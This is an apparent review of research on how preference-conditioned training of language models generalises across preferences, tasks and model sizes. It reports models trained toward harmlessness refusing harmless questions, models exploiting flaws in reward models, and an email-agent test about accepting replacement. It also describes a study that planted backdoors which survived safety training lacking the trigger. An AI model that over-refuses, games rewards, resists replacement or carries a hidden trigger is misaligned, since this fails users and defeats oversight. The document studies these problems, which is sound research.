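# How behaviours trained on stated preferences generalise as model size and training method change

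## What preference-conditioned training is and what counts as generalisation

Preference-conditioned training is further training that makes a language model's output depend on a preference or instruction in its context, the text it receives before it answers. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on user questions with a short prefix such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", varying the percentages between examples. They then asked the trained model which animals one can hunt for fun. When the prefix put all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, elk, bear and several others. When the weight was split evenly, it gave a similar list and added advice to check local laws and get a licence. When all the weight was on harmlessness, it declined to answer.

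The prefix is the condition, and its percentages form a preference vector, a list of non-negative weights that sum to one. During training, one scoring model rates each answer for harmlessness and another rates it for helpfulness, and the language model becomes more likely to give answers with a high weighted sum of the two scores. Suppose a refusal scores 2 for harmlessness and −1 for helpfulness, while a full answer scores 0 and 2. With weights of 80% on harmlessness and 20% on helpfulness, the weighted sum is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4 for the refusal and 0.4 for the full answer. With the weights reversed, it is −0.4 for the refusal and 1.6 for the full answer. The better answer to the same question depends on the prefix, so the model has to use the prefix to do well.

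Developers cannot train a model on every weighting, question and setting that will come up in use. It is still unclear how the model behaves in cases not covered in training, and whether a larger model or a different training method makes that behaviour more dependable.

### The training methods

A language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more targeted dataset. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides training after pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

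Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model prompts with example responses and raises the probability of each response, token by token. People or another model may write the examples. The model learns to reproduce whatever the examples contain.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one not. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a replacement for a longer procedure that first trains a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then optimises the language model against it. For a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, DPO minimises

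−log σ( β log [p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x)] )

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far p may move from p₀. Each update makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have a larger effect.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes responses, a reward model or a checking program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most versions also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: a reward model is accurate only for text similar to what it was trained on, and without the penalty the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. SFT usually trains on a fixed set of text that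 the model didn't write, whereas in RL the training text changes as the model does.

Midtraining comes between pretraining and fine-tuning and uses documents. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every stage of one open model family. The stages were, in order, up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion tokens of midtraining, a stage for long documents, and then SFT, DPO and RL. The midtraining data was mostly meant to improve mathematics, code and question answering. Alignment midtraining adds documents about how an AI should behave at this same stage. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, describe these documents as similar in form to pretraining text, without chat turns, and as a way to expose the model to facts, rules or motivations that should influence it later.

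Each training stage builds on the earlier ones, so an experiment that compares SFT with RL nearly always starts from a model that has already been through several stages, which differ between model families.

### The conditional objective

Ordinary SFT takes prompts x with responses y and maximises the average of

log p(y | x)

Conditional training adds the condition c and maximises the average of

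log p(y | c, x)

The difference matters most when the data contains conflicting behaviour. If half of the example responses to risky questions are refusals and half are full answers, a model trained without c can at best reproduce the mixture, p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(y | c, x), summed over the conditions, and refuse about half the time. With c, it can learn which behaviour belongs to which condition, so whoever writes the prompt can choose between them. The idea predates the prefix with percentages. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) marked stretches of pretraining text as good or bad, then prompted the trained model with the "good" marker.

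DPO and RL both give the model the condition c as an input. In DPO, every probability is conditioned on c as well as x, and c also determines which response counts as the preferred one. In RL, the model receives c before it writes, and c sets the weights in the reward. Lee and colleagues list published systems of all three types, including their own, which uses RL. They also point out a difference that the shared notation doesn't show. The conditioned DPO system learns only which of two responses has the higher weighted score, and its loss doesn't depend on the size of the gap, whereas RL uses the score itself.

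Whichever method a developer uses, the training objective directly constrains the model's behaviour only on combinations of condition c and prompt x like those in the training data. If the condition never occurred in training, the prompt is of a new kind, or c is missing, behaviour depends on what the model happened to learn from the examples and from earlier stages of training.

### Three arrangements

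Researchers combine conditions with training in three ways, and results from one do not carry over automatically to the others.

In the hunting example, the condition c is present both in training and in use. The developer wants the output to follow c, so the natural measure of success is steerability, which is how closely the output matches the goal stated in the context.

Inoculation prompting includes a condition during training and removes it in use, to stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait in its training data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, under the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. The training formula is the same as in the hunting example, but the developer now cares about p(y | x),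 the behaviour with no condition, which the training never optimised directly.

The remaining arrangement teaches the preference only through documents or examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discuss a written specification of good behaviour, then fine-tuned them on examples of that behaviour. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used examples alone, fine-tuning separate copies of a model on 4,000 preference pairs each, one copy per value. Strictly speaking, these are not preference-conditioned models, because nothing in the prompt selects the preference. They belong in the comparison because training a preference into the weights is the main alternative to stating it in the context.

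### Kinds of transfer

"Generalisation" refers to at least six things in this literature, each of which changes a different part of p(y | c, x).

- **Unseen preferences** (a new c): Lee and colleagues trained a model on one pair of objectives and tested it on another pair, changing only the prefix.
- **Unseen tasks** (a new x): Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes*, trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on science, planning and multilingual questions.
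- **Rewordings of the condition** (the same meaning in other words): a model trained on "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" meets "Safety matters four times as much as helpfulness".
- **Chat to agentic settings** (a new x, with tools and actions): Li and colleagues fine-tuned on single-turn conversations and tested the model as a company's email agent that finds out it may be replaced.
- **Prompts without the condition** (c removed): the Spanish instruction disappears, and the tester checks which language the model uses.
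- **Survival of later training** (new weights): Baines and colleagues midtrained a model to follow a charter, then fine-tuned it on data in which 2% of the examples favoured profit over the charter.

Many tests change several of these at once. The email-agent test has a much longer context than the training conversations and involves tools. The model must also discover for itself that it could misbehave, and behaving well means accepting its own replacement. If the model doesn't show the trained behaviour there, we can't tell why from the score alone.

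Training can also produce one kind of transfer without another. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers midtrained one model on stories of well-behaved AI systems and another on stories of badly behaved ones. The two models differed clearly on multiple-choice questions close to those stories, but showed no consistent difference in realistic chats or agentic tasks.

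Liu and colleagues measure transfer by how much training on one value changes a model's adherence to another. They place the model in scenarios where two values lead to different actions and rate from 0 to 1 how well its choices fit the value being measured. If adherence rises from a to a′, the transfer score is (a′ − a) / (1 − a), the share of the remaining gap to 1 that training closed. If it falls, the score is (a′ − a) / a. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 gives 0.5, and a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 gives −0.5. The score does not distinguish intended changes from side effects, which are unrequested changes in one attribute when training targeted another.

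Models that follow instructions may already respond to a prefix they have never trained on, so a good result on a new preference doesn't prove that training produced it. Lee and colleagues therefore gave the same prefixes to the base model, and only the difference between the trained model's results and the base model's counts as an effect of their training.

### Two meanings of scale

A claim that behaviour improves "with scale" can refer to model size or to the amount of data. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, compares models of one family from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. To study "data scale", Hou and colleagues keep their main model at seven billion parameters and increase the number of training examples, up to about 138,000. Korbak and colleagues also describe a scaling trend with data, in models that all have 124 million parameters but have processed different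 amounts of text.

Adding fine-tuning examples is a different experiment from adding midtraining documents. Li and colleagues held midtraining at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Baines and colleagues are unusual in varying model size and midtraining data separately. They used three models between 12 billion and 110 billion parameters, and between one million and one billion tokens of midtraining.

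The distinction between parameters and pretraining tokens matters because the two often grow together. As Canale notes, pretraining uses computing power most efficiently when both increase in equal proportion, so a larger model has typically also processed more text. Comparing a small released model with a large one therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size. From here on, "scale" by itself means the number of parameters.

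### Robust behaviour, wanted and unwanted

A behaviour is robust if it persists through changes like the six above. Robustness is useful when the behaviour is wanted, but a problem when the behaviour is a fault or someone planted it.

A backdoored model is a preference-conditioned model whose condition is secret. An attacker trains it to behave badly when a trigger appears in the prompt and normally otherwise. Canale planted such a backdoor in models of five sizes and then tried to remove it. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove it. When the training did not include the trigger, the backdoor survived at four of the five sizes. A finding that conditioned behaviour becomes more robust in larger models would therefore be good news for a developer who wants prefixes to work reliably, but bad news for one who is looking for a backdoor.

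Steerability carries a risk even without an attacker, because a model that follows "80% harmless" precisely may follow "0% harmless" just as precisely, and a user can type either.

Inoculation prompting is meant to keep an unwanted trait tied to the training instruction while letting a wanted trait appear in every context. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with a fixed instruction often ties both traits to the training context. They call this effect conditionalisation, meaning that a trained trait shows up much more strongly when features of the training context are present.

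### Five views

Researchers have defended five broad views about what makes conditioned behaviour generalise. The first is that a model trained on a range of preferences learns to interpret the condition itself, so a single model can serve preferences it never saw in training. The second is that larger models keep conditioned behaviour more reliably when circumstances change. The third is that the training objective (SFT, DPO or RL) matters more than the number of parameters. The fourth is that models generalise better when they learn the reasons for a behaviour before they see examples of it. The fifth and most sceptical view is that conditioning hides a behaviour without removing it, so a suitable prompt can bring it back.

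All five could be true of the same model. It might handle new weightings better than a smaller model, improve further after a change of objective or midtraining on reasons, and still keep an unwanted trait that returns when a prompt resembles the one used in training.

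## The view that one conditioned model can serve preferences it never saw

If training on many preferences teaches a model to follow the condition in its input, the model should also follow conditions missing from its training data. The strength of that claim depends on how the condition is new. A prefix specifying 73% harmlessness falls between weightings the model may have trained on, whereas one specifying humour may name an objective that training never rewarded. A user who mentions disliking long flights states a preference without numbers. The evidence is good for new weightings, more limited for new objectives, and mixed for preferences in ordinary language.

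### From two markers to scores in the prompt

In the pretraining experiment with "good" and "bad" markers, Korbak and colleagues wanted a model to learn from undesirable text without reproducing it. They scored the text with a reward model and compared five ways of using the scores on three tasks: avoiding toxic language, keeping personal information out of the output, and writing Python code that follows a style guide. One alternative to the markers was to delete low-scoring text, and another, unlikelihood training, kept the text but lowered its probability. Conditional training, which used the markers, gave the best trade-off between clean output and general ability. It cut undesirable content by up to a factor of ten and did better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback. Korbak reports two exceptions in the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*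 (2024). Unlikelihood training was more robust to deliberate attempts to provoke toxic text, and deletion gave better results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

The researchers said they were not sure whether the result, found at 124 million parameters, would hold at billions. The experiment used only two markers, so it had no unseen preference to test.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) later scaled conditional pretraining to three billion parameters and replaced the two markers with 844 features of meaning. The condition can request each feature, rule it out or leave it open. A separate encoder reads the features and passes them to the part of the model that writes text, and the text cannot change them. Steering had a stronger effect on this model than on Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size, whether Pythia was steered with ordinary prompts or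 with changes to its internal activations. The steering was also harder for an attacker to undo. Without an attack, however, steering had a still stronger effect on Pythia when Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same steered conversations, with the request written in the prompt.

Their method can also turn a one-sentence description of a new concept into a setting of the features. For concepts not used in the fitting, the similarity between this setting and one derived from examples was 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match. Matching on the feature descriptions alone gave 0.03. The method therefore extends to new concepts, though imprecisely. These results don't settle the earlier question about scale, because the conditions, architecture and tasks all differ from those of the 2023 experiment.

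Meanwhile, other researchers moved the condition from pretraining to supervised fine-tuning. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, fine-tuned a model on responses with attribute scores written into the prompt, so that a user could later ask for particular scores. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, did this with scores from reward models.

A requested score is a target level, not a weight. A user may want harmlessness to count four times as much as helpfulness, but that ratio doesn't determine which two scores to aim for or whether any response could achieve both. Rewards-in-Context therefore needs the range of each reward and a rule that converts weights into target scores.

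### Training on weightings

Newer systems put the preference weights into the prompt and train with RL, as in the hunting example. Each training question comes with a newly drawn vector of weights w, and the reward for a response with scores r is the weighted sum w·r, known as the scalarised reward. The model is trained to maximise the average of w·r across the weightings drawn. Ideally it ends up on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where no objective can improve without a loss on another, and moves along the front as the weights in the prompt change.

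Someone has to choose how often each weighting comes up, usually with a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its parameters α determine where the draws concentrate. For two objectives, α = (1, 1) makes all weightings equally likely, (5, 5) favours nearly even ones, and (0.5, 0.5) favours the extremes. When Lee and colleagues tried all three, (5, 5) worked best for harmlessness against helpfulness but worst for humour against helpfulness, where it produced outputs that hardly differed from one weighting to the next.

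Training to raise an average score can also worsen performance on rare cases. Suppose the hard weightings make up 10% of the draws. A change that gains one point on the other 90% and loses one point on the hard ones raises the average by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so training favours it.

MAESTRO, the system that Lee and colleagues built, adjusts the distribution during training to prevent this. Before each update of the model, it draws eight weightings, collects a response under each, and estimates for each parameter αᵢ how the average weighted score would change if αᵢ grew. Calling this estimate gᵢ, it then sets

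αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(−η gᵢ)

where η is a step size. If a larger αᵢ would raise the average score, αᵢ shrinks, and if it would lower the score, αᵢ grows. The draws therefore drift towards the weightings that the model currently serves worst. For this calculation MAESTRO replaces raw scores with approximate ranks within the batch, so that a reward model with a wide numerical range doesn't dominate. The language model itself still trains on the raw weighted sum.

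Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with four methods that take less computation than training a separate model for every weighting: Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups, Panacea and Rewards-in-Context. Rewarded Soups trains one model per objective and averages their parameters in the requested proportions. Bone Soups does the same with models trained on mixed objectives. Panacea puts the preference weights into the model's layers instead of the prompt. All the methods used Llama-2-7B. The table gives results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions, averaged over five runs. Hypervolume is the area of the score plane containing all the outcomes, down to a fixed reference point, that at least one of a model's results equals or beats.

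| Method | Hypervolume | Weighted score at the worst-served weighting | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

Training a separate model for each of eleven weightings took 102 GPU hours, and MAESTRO matched or exceeded those models too.

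MAESTRO's advantage nearly vanished on a summarisation task, where the objectives were a good summary and faithfulness to the original post. Its hypervolume was 1.48 against 1.47 for Bone Soups, and Bone Soups did better at its worst-served weighting. A prefix can change the output only as far as the rewards favour different outputs, and the two reward models in this task hardly conflict. When Lee and colleagues swapped in a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave almost identical responses at every weighting, and even separately trained models differed only slightly.

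The model also learns each objective as its reward model defines it. On a second dataset, models given a high weight on harmlessness refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while another harmlessness reward model that Lee and colleagues held back for testing penalised them. On BeaverTails, where refusal is often right, MAESTRO stayed ahead under the held-back reward models, and Rewards-in-Context fell far behind.

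### New weightings and new objectives

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most explicit test of unseen weightings. Its method, MOC, trains on eleven weightings of two objectives, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. The researchers drew four random groups of weightings outside this set and checked whether the model's outputs fell in the right order. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. MOC scored 1.0, the maximum, in all four groups, both for humour against helpfulness and for harmlessness against helpfulness. Rewards-in-Context scored between 0.6 and 1.0.

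However, this test is easy. The new weights were whole percentages, so none was more than five percentage points from a trained weight. A model that behaves well at 70% and 80% would have to be very erratic to fail at 73%. He and colleagues call this interpolation, and point out that once the training set includes both extremes, every valid weighting lies between trained ones. A harder test would use weightings from a whole region left out of training, such as everything above 50%.

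Control also becomes harder as the number of objectives grows. With harmlessness, helpfulness and humour together, MOC's average tau fell to 0.66 and Rewards-in-Context's fell to 0.33.

The main evidence for new objectives comes from a test in which Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO on one pair of objectives, then changed only the prefix to name another pair. They gave a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness prefixes about humour and helpfulness, and did the reverse with a second model. The trained models covered most of a front. The starting model barely changed its responses when given the same prefixes, and its range was four to five times narrower. Lee and colleagues conclude that training had taught the model to act on a stated preference, and not just a mapping tied to two particular objectives.

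This result calls for some caution because helpfulness appears in both pairs, so only one of the two objectives was new. The prompt also described that new objective, humour, telling the model to "keep it brief and casual" and add playful asides. A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness has already learned to move between brief refusals and long, detailed answers. Since the humour score is higher for short, casual replies than for long explanations, part of the apparent transfer could be a change in length. Testing a pair of objectives that were both absent from training and unrelated to length would show whether the model can transfer without relying on length.

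### Prompts or parameters

Putting the preference in the prompt may not be the best way to steer a model, though it is convenient. In *Conditional Language Policy*, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) build the model for each request by combining several copies of some of its parameters, in proportions set by the preference weights w. They found that this method steered better than prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) groups their system with Panacea because in both, the preference weights act on the model's parameters rather than only appearing in its input.

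MAESTRO's results seem to contradict the finding, because a model conditioned by its prompt clearly beat Panacea. But Lee and colleagues had to reimplement Panacea for their setting, and they did not compare against Conditional Language Policy. The two papers also agree that the distribution of training weightings matters. Wang and colleagues found prompt-conditioned models especially sensitive to it, a problem MAESTRO addresses with a changing distribution. Prompt conditioning may have looked worse in 2024 partly because the models had trained on the wrong mix of weightings.

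A November 2026 comparison gives stronger support to parameters. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) trained one adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model) for each objective. Their method, LambdaMix, adds the adapters in the proportions given by w and uses the same w to weight the rewards. They also trained a prompt-conditioned model on the same number of sampled responses, 32,000.

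On Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, moving the weight from one extreme to the other changed LambdaMix's average helpfulness score by up to 1.93 points and its harmlessness score by up to 1.98. The prompt-conditioned model's scores changed by up to 0.30 and 0.38. LambdaMix's scores also followed the weights more reliably. The eleven settings give twenty steps at which the weight on one of the objectives rises. That objective's score fell at one of these steps with LambdaMix and at five with prompts. Karouzos and Aletras suggest that a prompt-conditioned model must first learn how words about priorities should change its response, whereas mixing adapters changes the model directly.

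LambdaMix had twice as many trainable parameters, and MAESTRO was not among the methods tested, so it is unclear how much of the gap better training weightings would close. Adapters can handle any weighting of the objectives they were built for, but a new objective such as humour requires training another adapter. A prompt can at least name the new objective, so adapters are less able to accept a new kind of preference, even though they steer most strongly.

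### What a weighted sum cannot select

Even a model that follows every weighting perfectly may be unable to give some users what they want. Suppose that three responses to a question have these scores for harmlessness and helpfulness:

- A = (1.0, 0.1), a refusal
- B = (0.1, 1.0), a full answer
- C = (0.5, 0.5), a cautious partial answer

If w is the weight on harmlessness, the weighted sums are

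- A: w × 1.0 + (1 − w) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9w
- B: w × 0.1 + (1 − w) × 1.0 = 1 − 0.9w
- C: 0.5, whatever the weight

A and B both score 0.55 at w = 0.5. A scores above 0.55 for any larger w, and B does for any smaller w. C never wins, even though neither A nor B beats it on both objectives and it's the only acceptable response for a user who wants at least 0.4 on each. Writing "50% harmless, 50% helpful" doesn't help that user, because the training rewards a refusal or a full answer more than the compromise.

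This is a known limit of linear scalarisation, which reduces several objectives to a weighted sum. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover only the part of the front that some weighting selects. In theory, a model that can alternate loses nothing, since giving A and B half the time each averages (0.55, 0.55), which beats C on both objectives. But each user receives one answer, and refusing half the questions is different from answering all of them with care. Intermediate behaviour does appear in practice, as in the hunting example, where an even split produced a full list with advice about licences. The weights alone don't guarantee such an answer, because the reward models must also score it highly enough.

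MOC adds a second term to the objective that penalises the model when its average scores, put on a common scale, are far from w. With w = (0.5, 0.5), response C matches w exactly, unlike A. Because the penalty applies to averages, a model that alternated between A and B would also come close, so the term reduces the problem without removing it. The term still appears to matter for control. With Qwen2.5-7B, tau was 0.96 for the full method, 0.56 for the weighted sum alone and 0.02 for the penalty alone. MAESTRO trains on the weighted sum alone and can still be steered, so the weakness is not universal. MAESTRO describes its objectives in plain language, while MOC's prompts contain only markers and numbers, which may partly explain the difference.

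### Metrics that do not detect an ignored preference

Many of these comparisons rely on hypervolume, but a high hypervolume does not show that a model responds to its condition. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that play three video games. One agent received a preference vector, while two others received none and so could not follow it. A useful metric should at least distinguish the first agent from the other two.

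The conditioned agent did not consistently score higher on hypervolume than an unconditioned agent, which had no access to the preference. In Snake, the unconditioned agent scored 1.17 and the conditioned agent 1.02. In a team battle game, they scored 1.33 and 0.37 respectively. The unconditioned agent also scored higher in both games on expected utility, another common metric. In Tetris, the conditioned agent scored higher on both metrics.

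Both metrics score the set of outcomes an agent produced, regardless of which preference led to which outcome. For each weighting, expected utility uses the best outcome in the set, even if the agent produced it in response to a different weighting. A language model that gave its most helpful answers when asked for harmlessness and its most cautious answers when asked for helpfulness would get the same score as a model that did the reverse.

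de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose rank correlation between the weight on each objective and the reward the agent earns for it. In Tetris the correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87 for the three objectives. In Snake one objective reached 0.96, but another came out at −0.66, so that a higher weight on it led to less of it.

They did not test language models, but Karouzos and Aletras report a case that fits. They trained a control version of LambdaMix only on an even split. Changing the mixture afterwards moved its helpfulness by 0.12 points, yet its hypervolume was 0.82, compared with 0.78 for the prompt-conditioned model, which responded more to the preference. Ranking the two by hypervolume would put the less steerable model first.

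MAESTRO's higher hypervolume is therefore weaker evidence of steering than the range its outputs cover when the prefix changes. Rank correlation does not measure the size of the changes, so a model whose helpfulness rose by a hundredth of a point at each step would score a perfect 1. A convincing result needs the right order and a wide range. Where the condition states a target level, it also needs a small steering error, which is the distance between the level requested and the level delivered.

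### Preferences stated in words

In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (2024), Lee, Park and colleagues expressed preferences in words, as system messages, which are instructions a developer places before the user's first question. Their dataset paired about 65,000 user requests with 192,000 combinations of values, such as a preferred tone, level of expertise or amount of detail. They fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters, called Janus, and tested it on 921 requests with system messages that were not in its training data. Janus won or tied in 75.2% of comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct, 72.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% with GPT-4.

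This training uses far more varied conditions than the experiments with weights, and the test covers new preferences instead of new proportions. But the test can't show how much of the result depends on the special training. In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) used a test from the same project to measure how well models do with prompting alone. Each request was paired with four preferences from a pool of 107, and GPT-4o judged whether the response satisfied all four. Qwen3-8B satisfied them in 43% of cases without the preferences in the prompt and in 70% with them, although it had received no training on this task. Qwen3-0.6B improved much less, from 14% to 19%. Llama models showed the same pattern, rising from 34% to 66% at eight billion parameters and from 21% to 31% at one billion.

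Prompting an ordinary model worked less well for controlling the balance between preferences. Luo and colleagues varied the weights on humour and helpfulness for Qwen3-8B and compared prompting with three trained methods, including Rewards-in-Context. The trained methods shifted smoothly from one objective to the other as the weights changed, but they scored lower overall than prompting, which scored high but shifted unevenly. This suggests that current models can follow many unseen preferences without preference-conditioned training, and that the training adds finer control over how much each preference counts. Luo and colleagues think a mismatch between training and test data may explain the lower scores, and they found trained models exploiting flaws in the reward models.

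In real conversations, the preference may also be many turns old. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, built a benchmark called PrefEval from 3,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, across 20 topics. Some preferences are explicit, such as a stated dislike, while others are implicit and the model has to infer them from what the user chose or said. When the preference lay ten turns back, or about 3,000 tokens, most models followed it less than 10% of the time without a reminder. SFT on the benchmark's conversations improved this considerably. Transfer from explicit to implicit preferences is more demanding than transfer to a new percentage, because the model must work out the condition before it can follow it.

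In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) conditioned the model on a handful of the user's earlier choices between two responses, with no description of the user, so the model had to infer what that person likes. They trained on more than a million synthetic preferences and tested on up to 1,500 synthetic users, where the personalised responses won 87% of comparisons on average. With real people making the same kind of comparison, they won about 70%. Real users differ from simulated ones in ways that nobody designed, so the result with real people is among the better evidence that conditioned behaviour can reach preferences outside the training distribution. The drop of some 17 points roughly indicates how much performance is lost in moving from simulated to real users.

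Nearly all the direct tests of unseen weightings and objectives use models with seven or eight billion parameters. MAESTRO used only Llama-2-7B. He et al. also tried Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5, but tested their groups of unseen weightings only on Llama-2-7B. The Janus project compared models from 7 to 13 billion parameters, a range of less than a factor of two. LambdaMix covers a wider range, from 4 to 27 billion, but its three Qwen models come from three different generations, so they differ in more than size.

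One failed replication suggests that the starting model matters. Lee and colleagues applied an earlier method, which combines preference weights in the prompt with DPO, to Llama-2-7B, but the model's responses hardly varied with the weights. The original researchers had reported a wide range of behaviour with a larger model, but they had also trained for longer and updated all of its parameters. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how steerable the model was before training.

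## The view that larger models make conditioned behaviour more robust

Llama-2-7B hardly responded to preference weights, although a larger model had, which fits the wider view that conditioned behaviour becomes more dependable as models grow. One argument for this view is that larger models represent the things people state preferences about, such as tone, risk and honesty, in more detail, which conditioning can use. Another is that they need fewer examples to learn the underlying rule, so they are less likely to learn a shortcut that works only on the training data.

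If both ideas are right, a larger model should respond more strongly to a condition, leave the rest of the output unchanged, and keep following the condition when other text contradicts it. There is good evidence for the stronger response, but the evidence on the other two predictions is much less favourable.

### Early experiments

The view goes back to two papers from Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters a long prompt of 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. The prompt improved the models' choices on tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the benefit grew with size. It also lowered small models' scores on other tasks but had little effect on large models' scores. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request,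 yet models with the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour. The models seem to have picked up a general character from the examples and applied it to new cases.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a similar pattern when they changed the models' weights. RL for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered small models' scores on general language tests. The trained models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than the originals when the test prompts contained no worked examples, and about the same when the prompts included them. Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

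Their preference models, or reward models, are more relevant to conditioning. A preference model trained mainly on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. A model trained on both kinds of data had to infer from the conversation which standard applied. Larger preference models did better on both kinds at once, and their accuracy depended less on the proportions of the two in the training data.

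There is less evidence that larger models need fewer examples. Askell and colleagues gave preference models an extra stage of training on public data, such as votes on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, before fine-tuning them on as few as 500 pairs of responses. The extra stage clearly reduced the amount of fine-tuning data that large models needed. Large models therefore made good use of earlier preference data, but this doesn't show that size alone lets a model learn a new condition from fewer examples.

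### Stronger and more even steering

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent support for the view. It contains 345 dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government, each with an action that one value supports and another opposes. The condition is a description of a person who takes both values seriously but puts one first. The model has to decide whether that person would find the action acceptable.

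Steerability here is how far the description moves the model, as a share of the distance it could move. Suppose 0 means always siding with safety, 1 means always siding with self-esteem, and the model scores 0.6 without any description. If a description that puts safety first moves the score to 0.15, steerability towards safety is (0.6 − 0.15) / 0.6 = 0.75. If a description that puts self-esteem first moves it to 0.8, steerability towards self-esteem is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. The sum, 1.25, measures overall steerability, and the difference, 0.25, measures how lopsided it is.

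Lee, Kwon and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of five families. The larger models had higher overall steerability (p < 0.0001), and the smaller ones were more lopsided (p < 0.005). A lopsided model may appear to follow a condition when it is mostly acting on a preference it already had. Across all the models, a stronger initial preference for one value correlated modestly with weaker steering towards the other (−0.24). The correlation was stronger in the Qwen models (−0.63) and the Llama models (−0.55).

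Larger models did not improve in the same way when the person weighted both values equally, which made "ambiguous" the right answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Smaller → larger model | One value comes first | Both values count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → 72B | 68.8 → 91.7 | 42.6 → 38.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.3 70B | 54.1 → 82.8 | 51.6 → 51.9 |
| Mistral 24B → 123B | 81.0 → 85.2 | 62.0 → 62.9 |
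| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 86.3 → 92.7 | 26.5 → 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku → Sonnet | 87.1 → 93.9 | 53.3 → 49.3 |

Every larger model was better at applying a clear priority, but only GPT-4o was much better at recognising an even weighting. Developers therefore can't assume that a larger model will respect an even weighting more reliably.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias, tested four sizes each of two open model families, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. As the models grew, their answers under different political personas became easier to tell apart. Richer persona descriptions pushed answers further towards the economic extremes, but only in the larger models. Small models know less about political ideologies, so this suggests that a description works by drawing on knowledge the model already has. The result also fits the earlier finding that Qwen3-8B gained far more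 than Qwen3-0.6B from having a user's preferences in the prompt.

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), prompts that favoured either government power or individual rights had broadly similar effects across model sizes within Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral. Two of those families also appear in the persona experiments, where size did matter, so the difference may lie in the task. A prompt that favours one side of a single question is probably easier for a model to follow than a detailed persona.

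### Scoring models and subjective preferences

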